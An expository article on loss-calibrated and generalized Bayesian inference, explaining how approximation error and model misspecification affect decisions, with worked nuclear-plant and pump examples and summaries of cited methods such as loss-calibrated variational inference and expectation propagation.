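# Loss-calibrated and generalized Bayesian inference for decisions when the model is wrong

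## Why would inference need to know about the decision?

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which probabilities represent degrees of belief. An analyst writes down a model of how the data arise, assigns probabilities to the possible values of its parameters, and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule after seeing the data. Bayesian decision theory uses the updated probabilities to choose an action. The analyst assigns each possible mistake a loss, which measures how bad it would be, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

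In the textbook account, inference and choosing a decision are separate jobs, and whoever does the inference needs to know nothing about the decision. This assumes that the analyst can compute the revised probabilities exactly and that the model is right. In practice, the computation is usually approximate and the model is usually wrong. Loss-calibrated and generalized Bayesian inference are groups of methods that change the inference to deal with one or the other of these problems.

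### A plant that may overheat

*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) uses the example of a nuclear plant operator who is unsure of the plant's temperature and must either shut it down or keep it running. A variant with invented numbers is enough to define all the terms.

Suppose the operator records each day's peak temperature in degrees above normal, and the plant overheats if tomorrow's peak, $x$, exceeds 2.5. The *decision loss* $L(x,a)$ measures how bad action $a$ is when the outcome is $x$. Shutting down has a loss of 1 whatever happens. Running has a loss of 50 if the plant overheats and 0 otherwise.

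The operator's model is that daily peaks follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean $\theta$ and a standard deviation of 1. The *likelihood* $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that this model gives to the recorded data $D$ for each value of $\theta$. The *prior* $\pi(\theta)$ holds the operator's beliefs before any reading; say it is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, because the operator suspects that the plant runs slightly hot. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*:

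$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

With $n$ readings that average $\bar x$, the posterior here is normal with mean $(1+n\bar x)/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. The prior has the same effect as one extra reading of 1 degree.

The decision depends on tomorrow's peak, so the operator averages the model's predictions over the posterior to get the *posterior predictive*, and then computes the *expected loss* of each action:

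$$p(x\mid D)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,\qquad R(a)=\int L(x,a)\,p(x\mid D)\,dx .$$

The *Bayes action* is the action with the smallest $R(a)$. Running has an expected loss of 50 times the probability of overheating, so the operator should shut down whenever that probability is above 2%. If the readings average exactly zero, the calculation goes like this:

| Readings | Posterior mean | Probability of overheating | Expected loss of running | Bayes action |
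|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 14.4% | 7.2 | shut down |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.1% | 2.6 | shut down |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.8% | 0.9 | run |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.3 | run |

### Why the posterior can do without the loss

The formula for $R(a)$ uses the data only through the posterior, which does not depend on the loss. An operator can therefore compute the posterior once and reuse it for any loss. If the loss from overheating turns out to be 200 instead of 50, the tipping point drops from 2% to 0.5% and even the operator with a hundred readings should shut down, but the posterior doesn't change.

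*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) proves that minimizing expected posterior loss remains the best rule even when someone else picks the loss after looking at the data. Here, "best" means that the rule has the lowest loss on average over parameters drawn from the prior and data drawn from the likelihood.

So the separation of inference from decision is a theorem, which explains why so much research on Bayesian computation focuses on posteriors with no particular decision in mind. But the theorem applies to the exact posterior, and its guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the prior and likelihood describe.

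### When the posterior is only approximate

The plant's posterior has a simple formula because a normal prior and a normal likelihood give a normal posterior. Most models have no such formula because the integral $p(D)$, called the evidence, is hard to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) describes a model in which each of $n$ data points belongs to one of $K$ clusters. The evidence for this model is a sum over every possible assignment of points to clusters, which has $K^n$ terms, or about $10^{30}$ for two clusters and a hundred points.

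One way round this is to draw samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that become exact if they run for long enough. *Variational inference* is usually faster. It picks a simpler family $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, such as normal distributions, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is usually the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), the expected log ratio of two densities:

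$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta)\big],\qquad q^{*}=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big).$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average is over the first distribution, so the divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two generally gives a different number.

This looks circular, since the target contains the evidence that nobody could compute. The way out is to substitute Bayes' rule for $p(\theta\mid D)$. The evidence then separates off as a constant:

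$$\log p(D)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} .$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the second term must lower the first. Apart from $q$, the second term involves only the likelihood and the prior, both of which the analyst has. It is called the *evidence lower bound* because a KL divergence is never negative, so the term can never exceed $\log p(D)$.

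Any remaining gap between $q^{*}$ and the exact posterior is *approximation error*, and the bound does not depend on the decision. Suppose that, given the sensor readings, the plant is cool with probability 0.96 and dangerously hot with probability 0.04. Running has an expected loss of $50\times0.04=2$, so the operator should shut down. An approximation that drops the hot state has a KL divergence from the posterior of only $\log(1/0.96)$, about 0.04 using natural logarithms, but under it running has an expected loss of zero. An approximation that puts the hot state at 0.4, ten times too high, has a divergence of about 0.64 and leads to the right action. The first approximation is therefore much better by KL divergence, even though it leads the operator to keep running the plant.

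Lacoste-Julien and colleagues plot a continuous version of the problem. Their exact posterior has a large bump at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical point, and they approximate it with a single normal distribution. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ gives a normal that covers the large bump and puts almost no probability on the small one. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives a normal with the posterior's mean and variance, but it still understates the chance of a meltdown enough to cause the wrong choice.

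Not every approximation error matters, though. In *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, Plummer (2026) defines an approximate posterior as adequate for a decision, at tolerance $\epsilon$, if the expected loss of its Bayes action under the exact posterior is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. Many different distributions pass this test, and at zero tolerance they only have to lead to the same action as the exact posterior. In a two-way classification where every mistake has a loss of 1, choosing the less likely class when the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 raises the expected loss by only 0.04.

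Plummer also computes the smallest KL change that would flip such a classification. The same calculation for the cool-or-hot plant, whose tipping point is 2%, gives about 0.006. When losses are lopsided and the event is rare, a very small error can change the decision, and such losses are common in the decisions people worry about.

### When the likelihood is wrong

The other fault, misspecification, would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. A model is *misspecified* when no value of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Suppose the plant's true daily peaks are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, but the operator's model assumes a standard deviation of 1. No value of $\theta$ corrects this, because $\theta$ changes only the mean.

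An exact posterior still settles down in such a case. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove, under regularity conditions, that it shrinks to the *KL-optimal parameter*, the one whose model is closest in KL divergence to the true process $p_0$:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid\theta)\big)=\arg\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta)\big].$$

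The KL divergence here compares two distributions over data, the truth and a model, whereas variational inference uses it to compare two distributions over parameters, an approximation and a posterior. Here, its minimum stays above zero no matter how good the computation is.

More data will not help, and the reason is visible once the posterior is written as the solution to an optimization problem. For independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, give it as

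$$p(\theta\mid D)=\arg\min_{q}\left\{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\Big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)}{n}\right\},$$

where $q$ ranges over all distributions. Multiplied by $-n$, the expression in braces is the evidence lower bound again. The prior appears only in the last term, which has $n$ underneath it and fades to nothing. The likelihood appears in an average, and an average does not fade. It converges to its expected value under the true process, and the $q$ that minimizes this limit puts all its mass on $\theta^{*}$. A bad prior is thus a temporary problem (unless it rules $\theta^{*}$ out altogether), while a bad likelihood is permanent.

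Variational inference has approximation error because it searches a restricted family instead of all distributions. Misspecification is a separate error in the formula's $\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ term, which is the same whichever distributions the search covers.

In the plant, $\theta^{*}$ is 0. As readings accumulate, the model's probability of overheating falls to 0.6% and its expected loss from running falls to 0.3. The true probability is 10.6%, so the true expected loss from running is 5.3, compared with 1 for shutting down. After a single reading of zero, an operator would have correctly shut down the plant, because uncertainty about the mean and a pessimistic prior happened to make up for the spread missing from the model. After a hundred readings, the operator runs the plant, so the extra evidence has made the decision worse.

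The stated uncertainty is wrong too. Kleijn and van der Vaart use this same model, a normal with variance fixed at 1, to show that Bayesian intervals for the parameter can have any coverage from nearly 0 to nearly 1. With a true standard deviation of 2, a 95% interval contains $\theta^{*}$ about 67% of the time.

Anyone who plotted a hundred readings from this plant would notice the spread and let the model estimate it. Fixing the model is the best option when someone can see what is wrong with it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, agrees that a better model would remove many of these difficulties, but adds that even some very complex models may be misspecified, and that a more flexible model can be harder to interpret and take longer to compute.

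With enough data, misspecification causes more predictive error than the variational approximation does. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, measure both errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The approximation error is the distance between the variational and exact posterior predictives, and the misspecification error is the distance between the exact posterior predictive and the truth. They prove that the ratio of the first error to the second goes to zero as data accumulate. The variational posterior ends up at the same $\theta^{*}$ as the exact one, because the simple family includes distributions with all their mass on one point.

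They checked this by fitting deliberately wrong models, such as a 10-topic model of documents generated by a 15-topic process. With about 200 documents or more, variational inference and a sampling method were similarly close to the limiting posterior and predicted similarly well. For prediction, they advise improving the model before improving the approximation.

That advice needs some care when applied to decisions, because the theorem concerns the limit of large samples and assumes a unique $\theta^{*}$ and a search that finds the best member of the family. With a finite sample, an approximation error of 0.01 in total variation could move the plant's expected loss by 0.5, half the loss from a shutdown. The wrong likelihood is probably the larger problem when data are plentiful and the stakes are moderate, but when data are scarce and the loss comes from a rare disaster, either the likelihood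 or the approximation error could change the decision.

### Three actions that can differ

"The optimal action" could now mean any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them:

$$a_{\text{post}}=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid D)}L(x,a),\quad a_{\text{KL}}=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid\theta^{*})}L(x,a),\quad a_{\text{true}}=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{p_0}L(x,a).$$

The action $a_{\text{post}}$ is the Bayes action under the exact posterior given the current data. As data accumulate, it normally becomes $a_{\text{KL}}$, the action implied by the KL-optimal parameter. The operator wants to take $a_{\text{true}}$, the action with the lowest loss in the real world. After one reading of zero, $a_{\text{post}}$ and $a_{\text{true}}$ are both to shut down, while $a_{\text{KL}}$ is to run. After a hundred readings, $a_{\text{post}}$ is also to run.

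The mismatch leads to *regret*, the extra expected loss of an action compared with $a_{\text{true}}$ under the true process. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the model family contains the truth, the regret of fitting by maximum likelihood and then optimizing shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the misspecified plant, the regret approaches 4.3 as $n$ grows.

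When the model is wrong, the KL-optimal parameter fits the data best but also need not lead to the best decision in its family. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the parameter whose implied decision has the lowest true cost. Any $\theta$ above about 0.45 gives the wrong average temperature for the plant, yet it leads the operator to shut down.

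Three families of method respond to these faults:

- Loss-calibrated inference alters the search for an approximate posterior so that the result yields good actions under a stated loss; its designers built it for approximation error, and its target is $a_{\text{post}}$.
- Gibbs posteriors put a loss on the data in the place of the log-likelihood, and they are meant for analysts whose likelihood is wrong or who have none.
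- Tempered posteriors, which include the Safe Bayes procedure, keep the likelihood but raise it to a power $\eta$, usually below 1, to limit the overconfidence that a wrong likelihood can cause.

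## How does loss calibration change a posterior approximation?

A loss-calibrated search selects for high expected utility as well as a small KL divergence from the exact posterior, so it can choose an approximation that fits worse overall but leads to a better action.

### Grading an approximation by its action

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues start with a measure of the harm that an approximation does. Write $p$ for the exact posterior, $q$ for an approximation and $L(\theta,a)$ for the expected loss of action $a$ when the parameter is $\theta$. Each distribution then has its own expected loss and its own Bayes action, and the measure compares the two actions under the exact posterior:

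$$R_q(a)=\int q(\theta)L(\theta,a)\,d\theta,\qquad a_q=\arg\min_a R_q(a),\qquad d_L(p\,\|\,q)=R_p(a_q)-R_p(a_p).$$

The analyst uses the approximation to choose an action, then uses the exact posterior to calculate how much worse that action is than the best one. The result, $d_L$, is never negative and is zero whenever both distributions lead to the same action. The tolerance $\epsilon$ in Plummer's definition of adequacy is an upper bound on $d_L$.

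Suppose the plant has a cooling pump that is either sound or faulty, and the operator must decide whether to call out a repair crew tonight. Waiting has a loss of 10 if the pump is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Calling the crew has a loss of 5 if the pump is sound and 0 if it is faulty. The exact posterior probability of a fault is 40%, so waiting has an expected loss of 4 and calling has an expected loss of 3. Suppose also that the approximating family contains only two distributions, one with a 25% chance of a fault and one with a 60% chance:

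| Approximation | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | Loss of waiting under $q$ | Loss of calling under $q$ | Action | $d_L(p\,\|\,q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% fault | 0.050 | 2.5 | 3.75 | wait | 1 |
| 60% fault | 0.081 | 6 | 2 | call | 0 |

The 25% approximation is closer by KL divergence, in either direction, and it leads to the wrong action.

KL divergence is itself a case of $d_L$, for one particular decision. Let the action be to announce a probability density $h$ over $\theta$, and let the loss be $-\log h(\theta)$, which is small if the announced density is high at the true value. The best density to announce under $q$ is $q$ itself, so

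$$d_L(p\,\|\,q)=-\int p(\theta)\log q(\theta)\,d\theta+\int p(\theta)\log p(\theta)\,d\theta=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ calibrates the approximation $q$ for the task of describing the whole posterior $p$. Standard variational inference minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead, so it is not calibrated even for that task.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues compare the two criteria under squared-error loss for Gaussian process regression, which puts a joint normal distribution over the values of an unknown function. In this setting, $d_L$ depends only on the approximation's mean and weights errors in the mean by where future inputs will fall. KL divergence weights the same errors by the precision of the exact posterior. If the family contains the exact mean, minimizing either criterion recovers it. But if the analyst restricts the mean to a few data points to save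 computation, the approximation that minimizes KL divergence can have a higher expected squared error than another member of the family.

In the power-plant example, minimizing $d_L$ produces a normal distribution that misses much of the posterior's shape but still leads to the right action, a shutdown. Since there are only two actions, $d_L$ depends only on whether a distribution leads to the right one, and infinitely many normals tie for best.

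However, the analyst cannot minimize $d_L$ directly, because it contains $R_p$, an average over the exact posterior, which the analyst could not compute in the first place. When there are few actions, $d_L$ is also flat almost everywhere, so its slope cannot guide a search.

### A bound on expected utility

The way round this resembles the derivation of the evidence lower bound. First turn the loss into a utility by subtracting it from a constant $M$ that is larger than any possible loss, so that $u(\theta,a)=M-L(\theta,a)$ is always positive. Minimizing expected loss is then the same as maximizing the expected utility $G(a)=\int p(\theta\mid D)\,u(\theta,a)\,d\theta$, or its logarithm. Multiply and divide by $q$ inside the integral:

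$$\log G(a)=\log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(\theta\mid D)\,u(\theta,a)}{q(\theta)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid D)\,u(\theta,a)}{q(\theta)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)+\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(\theta,a)].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downward, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). One part of the right-hand side is the usual variational objective, which the analyst can replace with the evidence lower bound because the two differ only by the constant $\log p(D)$. The other is the *utility term*, which is high if the action does well across the parameter values that are likely under $q$.

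The gap between the two sides of the inequality is also a KL divergence:

$$\log G(a)-\text{bound}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\tilde p_a\big),\qquad \tilde p_a(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta\mid D)\,u(\theta,a)}{G(a)}.$$

The *utility-weighted posterior* $\tilde p_a$ is the exact posterior with extra weight on the parameter values at which action $a$ has high utility. For a fixed action, maximizing the bound fits $q$ to $\tilde p_a$ instead of to the exact posterior.

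Lacoste-Julien and colleagues maximize the bound by adapting expectation-maximization. They choose the $q$ closest to $\tilde p_a$ for the current action $a$, then choose the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(\theta,a)]$, and repeat both updates until the action stops changing.

For the pump, take $M=11$, just above the largest loss. Waiting has a utility of 11 if the pump is sound and 1 if it is faulty, and calling has a utility of 6 or 11. The four combinations give these values, using natural logarithms:

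| Approximation | Action | $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | Utility term | Bound | Exact $\log G(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% fault | wait | −0.050 | 1.798 | 1.749 | 1.946 |
| 25% fault | call | −0.050 | 1.943 | 1.893 | 2.079 |
| 60% fault | wait | −0.081 | 0.959 | 0.878 | 1.946 |
| 60% fault | call | −0.081 | 2.155 | 2.074 | 2.079 |

The algorithm starts with the 25% approximation, which ordinary variational inference would return. The utility term for this approximation is higher for calling, so the algorithm chooses to call. The utility-weighted posterior for calling has a 55% chance of a fault, so the next update moves to the 60% approximation, where the algorithm stops. The operator is better off because the algorithm ends with the right action, even though the new approximation overstates the chance of a fault.

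The first update selected calling even though waiting has the lower expected loss under the 25% approximation. The update maximizes the average log utility, and the log falls steeply as utility approaches zero, so the near-zero utility of waiting on a faulty pump greatly lowered the average for waiting. The algorithm's action need not be the Bayes action under the final $q$. The action update can also be hard to compute.

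For both reasons, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose a simpler version. When $M$ is much larger than the losses, $\log(1-L/M)$ is approximately $-L/M$, and the updates become

$$q\leftarrow\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\Big\{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\tfrac{1}{M}R_q(a)\Big\},\qquad a\leftarrow\arg\min_a R_q(a).$$

This version always ends with the Bayes action under $q$, but for moderate $M$ its steps no longer increase a lower bound on any quantity. Its result also depends on the starting point. In the pump example with $M=11$, starting from the 25% approximation leads to the decision to wait. Given that decision, the 25% approximation has the lower score (0.28 against 0.63), so the algorithm keeps it and stops at the wrong answer. Starting from the decision to call, the algorithm moves to the 60% approximation and stays there.

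This happens because the search favours approximations under which the current action looks good. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues find the same pattern in the gradient of their algorithm for Gaussian process classification. The gradient has three parts, which come from the prior, the likelihood and the loss. The loss part pushes the predictions towards the previous decision at each test point, in proportion to the loss if that decision is wrong. They describe this part as a loss on data labelled by the algorithm's own previous best guess.

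### Why the constant matters

Adding a constant to every utility raises all expected utilities equally, so the Bayes action stays the same. But it can change which approximation and action maximize the bound, because the bound contains the logarithm of utility, which responds to ratios. With $M=11$, waiting on a sound pump has 11 times the utility of waiting on a faulty one. With $M=30$, the utilities are 30 and 20, a ratio of only 1.5. The utility-weighted posterior for calling then has a 44% chance of a fault, much closer to the exact 40%. The bound is now highest, by 0.003, for the 25% approximation combined with waiting, so calibration no longer helps.

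Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, analyse this in general. Take a utility whose lowest value is zero, multiply it by $\alpha$ and add $\beta$. For positive $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log(\alpha u+\beta)\big]=\log\beta+\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,u\Big)\Big].$$

Only the last term affects the choice of $q$, and it shrinks to zero as $\beta$ grows. Calibration is strongest at $\beta=0$, where $\alpha$ only adds a constant and so doesn't affect $q$. For a problem stated in losses, $\beta=0$ corresponds to setting $M$ to the largest possible loss. As $M$ goes to infinity, the method reduces to ordinary variational inference. This can also be seen in the simplified updates, where $M$ divides the only term that contains the loss.

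Many common losses have no maximum. Squared error grows without limit, and even a finite maximum may be so much larger than typical losses that calibration has almost no effect. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues offer two remedies. Both begin by running ordinary variational inference and recording the loss on each training example:

- In one, the analyst sets $M$ to a high percentile of those losses, such as the 90th, and uses the simplified objective, the evidence lower bound minus $\frac1M\mathbb{E}_q[L]$. The simplification is necessary because some losses now exceed $M$, and a negative utility has no logarithm.
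- In the other, the analyst defines the utility as $e^{-L/M}$, with the same percentile for $M$. This is always positive, but it is not a linear function of the loss, so the action with the highest expected utility may no longer be the one with the lowest expected loss.

Both remedies make $M$ a tuning parameter, so two analysts who agree about the model, the data and the losses can get different approximations because they chose different percentiles. This is awkward for a method whose appeal comes from decision theory, which uses no such constant.

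### Neural networks and continuous decisions

The original algorithm relied on closed-form updates for a simple model. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend it to networks with a posterior over their weights. They approximate that posterior with dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units on each pass, so that repeated passes behave like draws from a distribution over weights. Write $z_i$ for an input, such as a set of blood tests, $y_i$ for its true label and $a_i$ for the label that the system assigns. Their training objective, to be minimized, is

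$$-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid z_i,\hat\theta_i)+\|\theta\|^2-\sum_i\log\sum_{c}u(c,a_i)\,p(c\mid z_i,\hat\theta_i),$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is a random draw of the weights and $c$ runs over the possible labels. The first two terms are the standard objective for a dropout network, and the last is the new penalty. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pass each input in a batch through the network several times with different units switched off.
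2. Assign the label with the highest utility, averaged over those passes.
3. Draw new weights and take one gradient step on the objective, holding the assigned labels fixed.

Their medical example converts costs into utilities. A correct diagnosis costs nothing and has utility 2, telling a moderately ill patient that they are healthy costs £50 and has utility 1, and telling a severely ill patient the same costs £100 and has utility 0. Suppose a network gives a patient probabilities of 0.5 for healthy, 0.2 for moderate and 0.3 for severe. Under the full table of utilities, the expected utility is 1.2 for diagnosing healthy, 1.39 for moderate and 1.43 for severe. The system therefore assigns "severe", although "healthy" is the most probable label. The penalty for this patient is $-\log 1.43$.

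A more common way to reduce a network's mistakes on important classes is to give those classes more weight in the likelihood. Cobb and colleagues object that this changes the model of the data. The likelihood describes how noisy the labels are, so adding weight to some classes changes the noise assumed in their labels, and if some of those labels are wrong, the network will fit the errors more closely. The utility penalty leaves the likelihood unchanged.

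Classification lets the algorithm try every possible label. A forecast of a temperature or a dose has a continuum of possible values, and Kuśmierczyk and colleagues deal with that case. They estimate the utility term from random draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(\theta,a)]\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_{st},a)\Big),\qquad \theta_s\sim q,\quad x_{st}\sim p(x\mid\theta_s).$$

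To optimize this, they need to know how each draw would move if $q$ changed slightly, so they write each draw as a smooth function of standard noise. For example, a draw from a normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ is $m+s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, and its derivatives with respect to $m$ and $s$ are 1 and $\varepsilon$. They do this for the outcomes as well as the parameters, so that one gradient method can adjust the approximation and the decisions together. The estimate has a small bias, because the log of a sample average is a biased estimate of the log of the true average.

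For some losses, the simplified objective makes the action update easy. The best action is the predictive distribution's mean for squared error, its median for absolute error, and a chosen quantile if overestimates and underestimates are penalized differently. The algorithm can compute the action from predictive samples. In one test, calibration took about ten times as long as ordinary variational inference.

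### Rare disasters and expectation propagation

The pump example has moderate losses on both sides. The variational version has a weakness in the earlier shutdown decision, where there is a 4% chance that the plant is dangerously hot. Neither action's utility-weighted posterior gives the hot state more probability than the ordinary posterior does. Shutting down has a loss of 1 in either state, so its utility is constant and its utility-weighted posterior is the same as the posterior. Running has a high utility if the plant is cool and a very low one if it is hot, so with $M=51$ its utility-weighted posterior puts the hot state at 0.08%.

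In this case, maximizing the bound selects the wrong action. The exact log utilities are 3.892 for running and 3.912 for shutting down, so shutting down is better. But if the family contains only the two approximations discussed earlier, one that drops the hot state and one that gives it 40% probability, the bound is highest for running with the hot state dropped, at 3.891. Its best value for shutting down is 3.871. The bound is nearly exact for running because a distribution with no hot state fits that action's utility-weighted posterior very well.

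A similar mechanism may explain a result in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022). Morais and Pillow simulate a nuclear reactor whose temperature has a posterior with two bumps, the smaller one in the meltdown region, and approximate it with a single normal distribution. Both ordinary and loss-calibrated variational inference lead the operator to leave the reactor on. Their utility for leaving it on during a meltdown is zero, so the utility-weighted posterior for that action has no probability above the critical temperature. Only one bump remains, which a normal distribution can match.

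Morais and Pillow replace the variational search with *expectation propagation*. A posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood factor for each data point, and this method replaces each likelihood factor with a simple factor, or *site*. It improves the sites one at a time. For each site, it restores the true factor, finds the simple distribution that matches the mean and variance of the result, and solves for the new site that would produce that distribution. The matching step minimizes a KL divergence with the more accurate distribution as the first argument, which penalizes an approximation for leaving out regions that have substantial probability.

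Expected utility is also a product of factors, with the utility function as one more, so they add a site for the utility and update it as follows:

1. Divide the utility site out of the current approximation. What remains is an approximation to the ordinary posterior.
2. Choose the action with the highest expected utility under that distribution.
3. Multiply the distribution by the true utility function for that action, and find the simple distribution with the same mean and variance as the product.
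4. Divide to obtain the new utility site.

The utility site stays in place while the algorithm updates the data sites, so the decision influences the whole approximation. The result approximates the utility-weighted posterior, and removing the utility site leaves an approximation to the posterior. In the reactor example, this was the only one of the four methods that led to a shutdown, and its normal approximation overstated the smaller bump. Uncalibrated expectation propagation was among the methods that failed. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and the reactor is a single example chosen to illustrate the method. In wider tests, the method improved very little on ordinary expectation propagation.

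### Correcting the predictions afterwards

All these algorithms must run again whenever the utility changes. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, consider this a serious practical drawback and find it conceptually unappealing for a posterior to change when the prior and the data have not. Each method of inference also needs its own calibrated variant, which may be hard to design.

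They leave the posterior approximation alone and correct the predictions. Let $\hat p(y\mid z)$ be the predictive distribution from any approximate method. They train a second network, $r(y\mid z)$, on a set of inputs $z_1,\dots,z_N$ to maximize

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{r(y\mid z_n)}\big[\log u(y,a_n)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(r(y\mid z_n)\,\|\,\hat p(y\mid z_n)\big)\Big\},$$

alternating between the network and the actions $a_n$. This is the earlier bound with predictions in the place of parameters, and for fixed actions its target is $\hat p(y\mid z_n)$ weighted by utility. The procedure needs neither labels nor the original training data. A new utility requires only a new second network, and a decision then takes one pass through that network.

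Such a correction is limited because it adds no information about the exact posterior beyond what $\hat p$ contains. If the second network could represent any distribution at every input, the bound would be exact, and the action that maximizes it would be the one already best under $\hat p$. In their experiments, Vadera and colleagues maximize the simplified objective with $-L/M$. When $M$ is small, the best action under this objective can differ from the best action under $\hat p$, but the difference comes from $M$, not from the exact posterior. Any real improvement probably comes from how a single network smooths its predictions across inputs.

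*Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019), which Vadera and colleagues cite as an inspiration, also works after inference, but it changes the decision rule. It maps the approximate predictions to an action with a flexible function, tuned to lower the risk for that particular approximation, instead of computing the Bayes action from them. This can compensate for a systematic fault in the approximation without altering the approximation.

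### What the utility term leaves out

The term that all the loss-calibrated bounds share is the expected log utility, and it depends on outcomes only through the model's own predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log u(\theta,a)]=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\int p(x\mid\theta)\,u(x,a)\,dx\Big].$$

The observed data influence $q$ through the evidence lower bound but, as Kuśmierczyk and colleagues note, do not appear in this term. In the neural-network objective, for example, the first term uses the recorded label $y_i$, whereas the penalty sums utilities over every possible label, weighted by the network's own probabilities. Suppose the patient in the earlier example, whom the system diagnosed as severely ill, is recorded as "healthy". The likelihood term raises the probability of "healthy", while the penalty raises the probability of "severe", the label for which the assigned diagnosis has its highest utility.

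Loss calibration is sensible if the model is right and only the computation is poor, but it doesn't protect against a wrong likelihood. In the plant example, the misspecified model's estimate of the expected loss from running is low after a hundred readings. The utility term uses that estimate, so even a perfect loss-calibrated search would end at $a_{\text{post}}$ and leave the plant running.

A decision loss can use real outcomes instead. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) trains a forecasting model by finding the best action under its forecast and computing the loss of that action for the outcome that occurred. In the plant example, that loss would be 50 on every day that the operator ran the plant and it overheated, so the average would approach the true expected loss of 5.3 whatever the model predicted. The decision loss is a *proper* scoring rule, which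 means that no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. But many other forecasts can tie with the true distribution, because all forecasts that lead to the same action have the same score. The training objective therefore combines the decision loss with the energy score, a general measure of how well a set of forecast samples matches the outcome.

### The smallest repair

Loss-calibrated algorithms can move an approximation much further than the decision requires. The 25% approximation for the pump would lead to the right action if its probability of a fault rose to one third, where calling and waiting have equal expected losses. That change has a KL divergence of 0.017 from the original. The calibrated algorithm moved to the 60% approximation, which has a KL divergence of 0.27, because the family contained no closer alternative.

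Plummer turns this comparison into a general framework. Given a baseline approximation $Q_0$, the *repair radius* is the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$ among all distributions $Q$ that are adequate for the decision at tolerance $\epsilon$. It is zero if the baseline is adequate. If the baseline is adequate with some margin, the *failure radius* is the smallest divergence from it at which a distribution could lead to an action that is worse than the tolerance allows. Both radii measure divergence from the baseline, whereas variational inference measures divergence from the exact posterior.

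For estimating a number under squared-error loss, with a normal baseline, the repair radius has a simple formula. The Bayes action is the mean, and an estimate $a$ has an excess expected loss of $(a-m_P)^2$, where $m_P$ is the exact posterior mean. An estimate is thus acceptable if it lies within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of $m_P$. If the baseline has mean $m_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the cheapest way to move its mean is to slide the whole distribution along, and

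$$\text{repair radius}=\frac{\big(|m_0-m_P|-\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big)_+^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces a negative value with zero.

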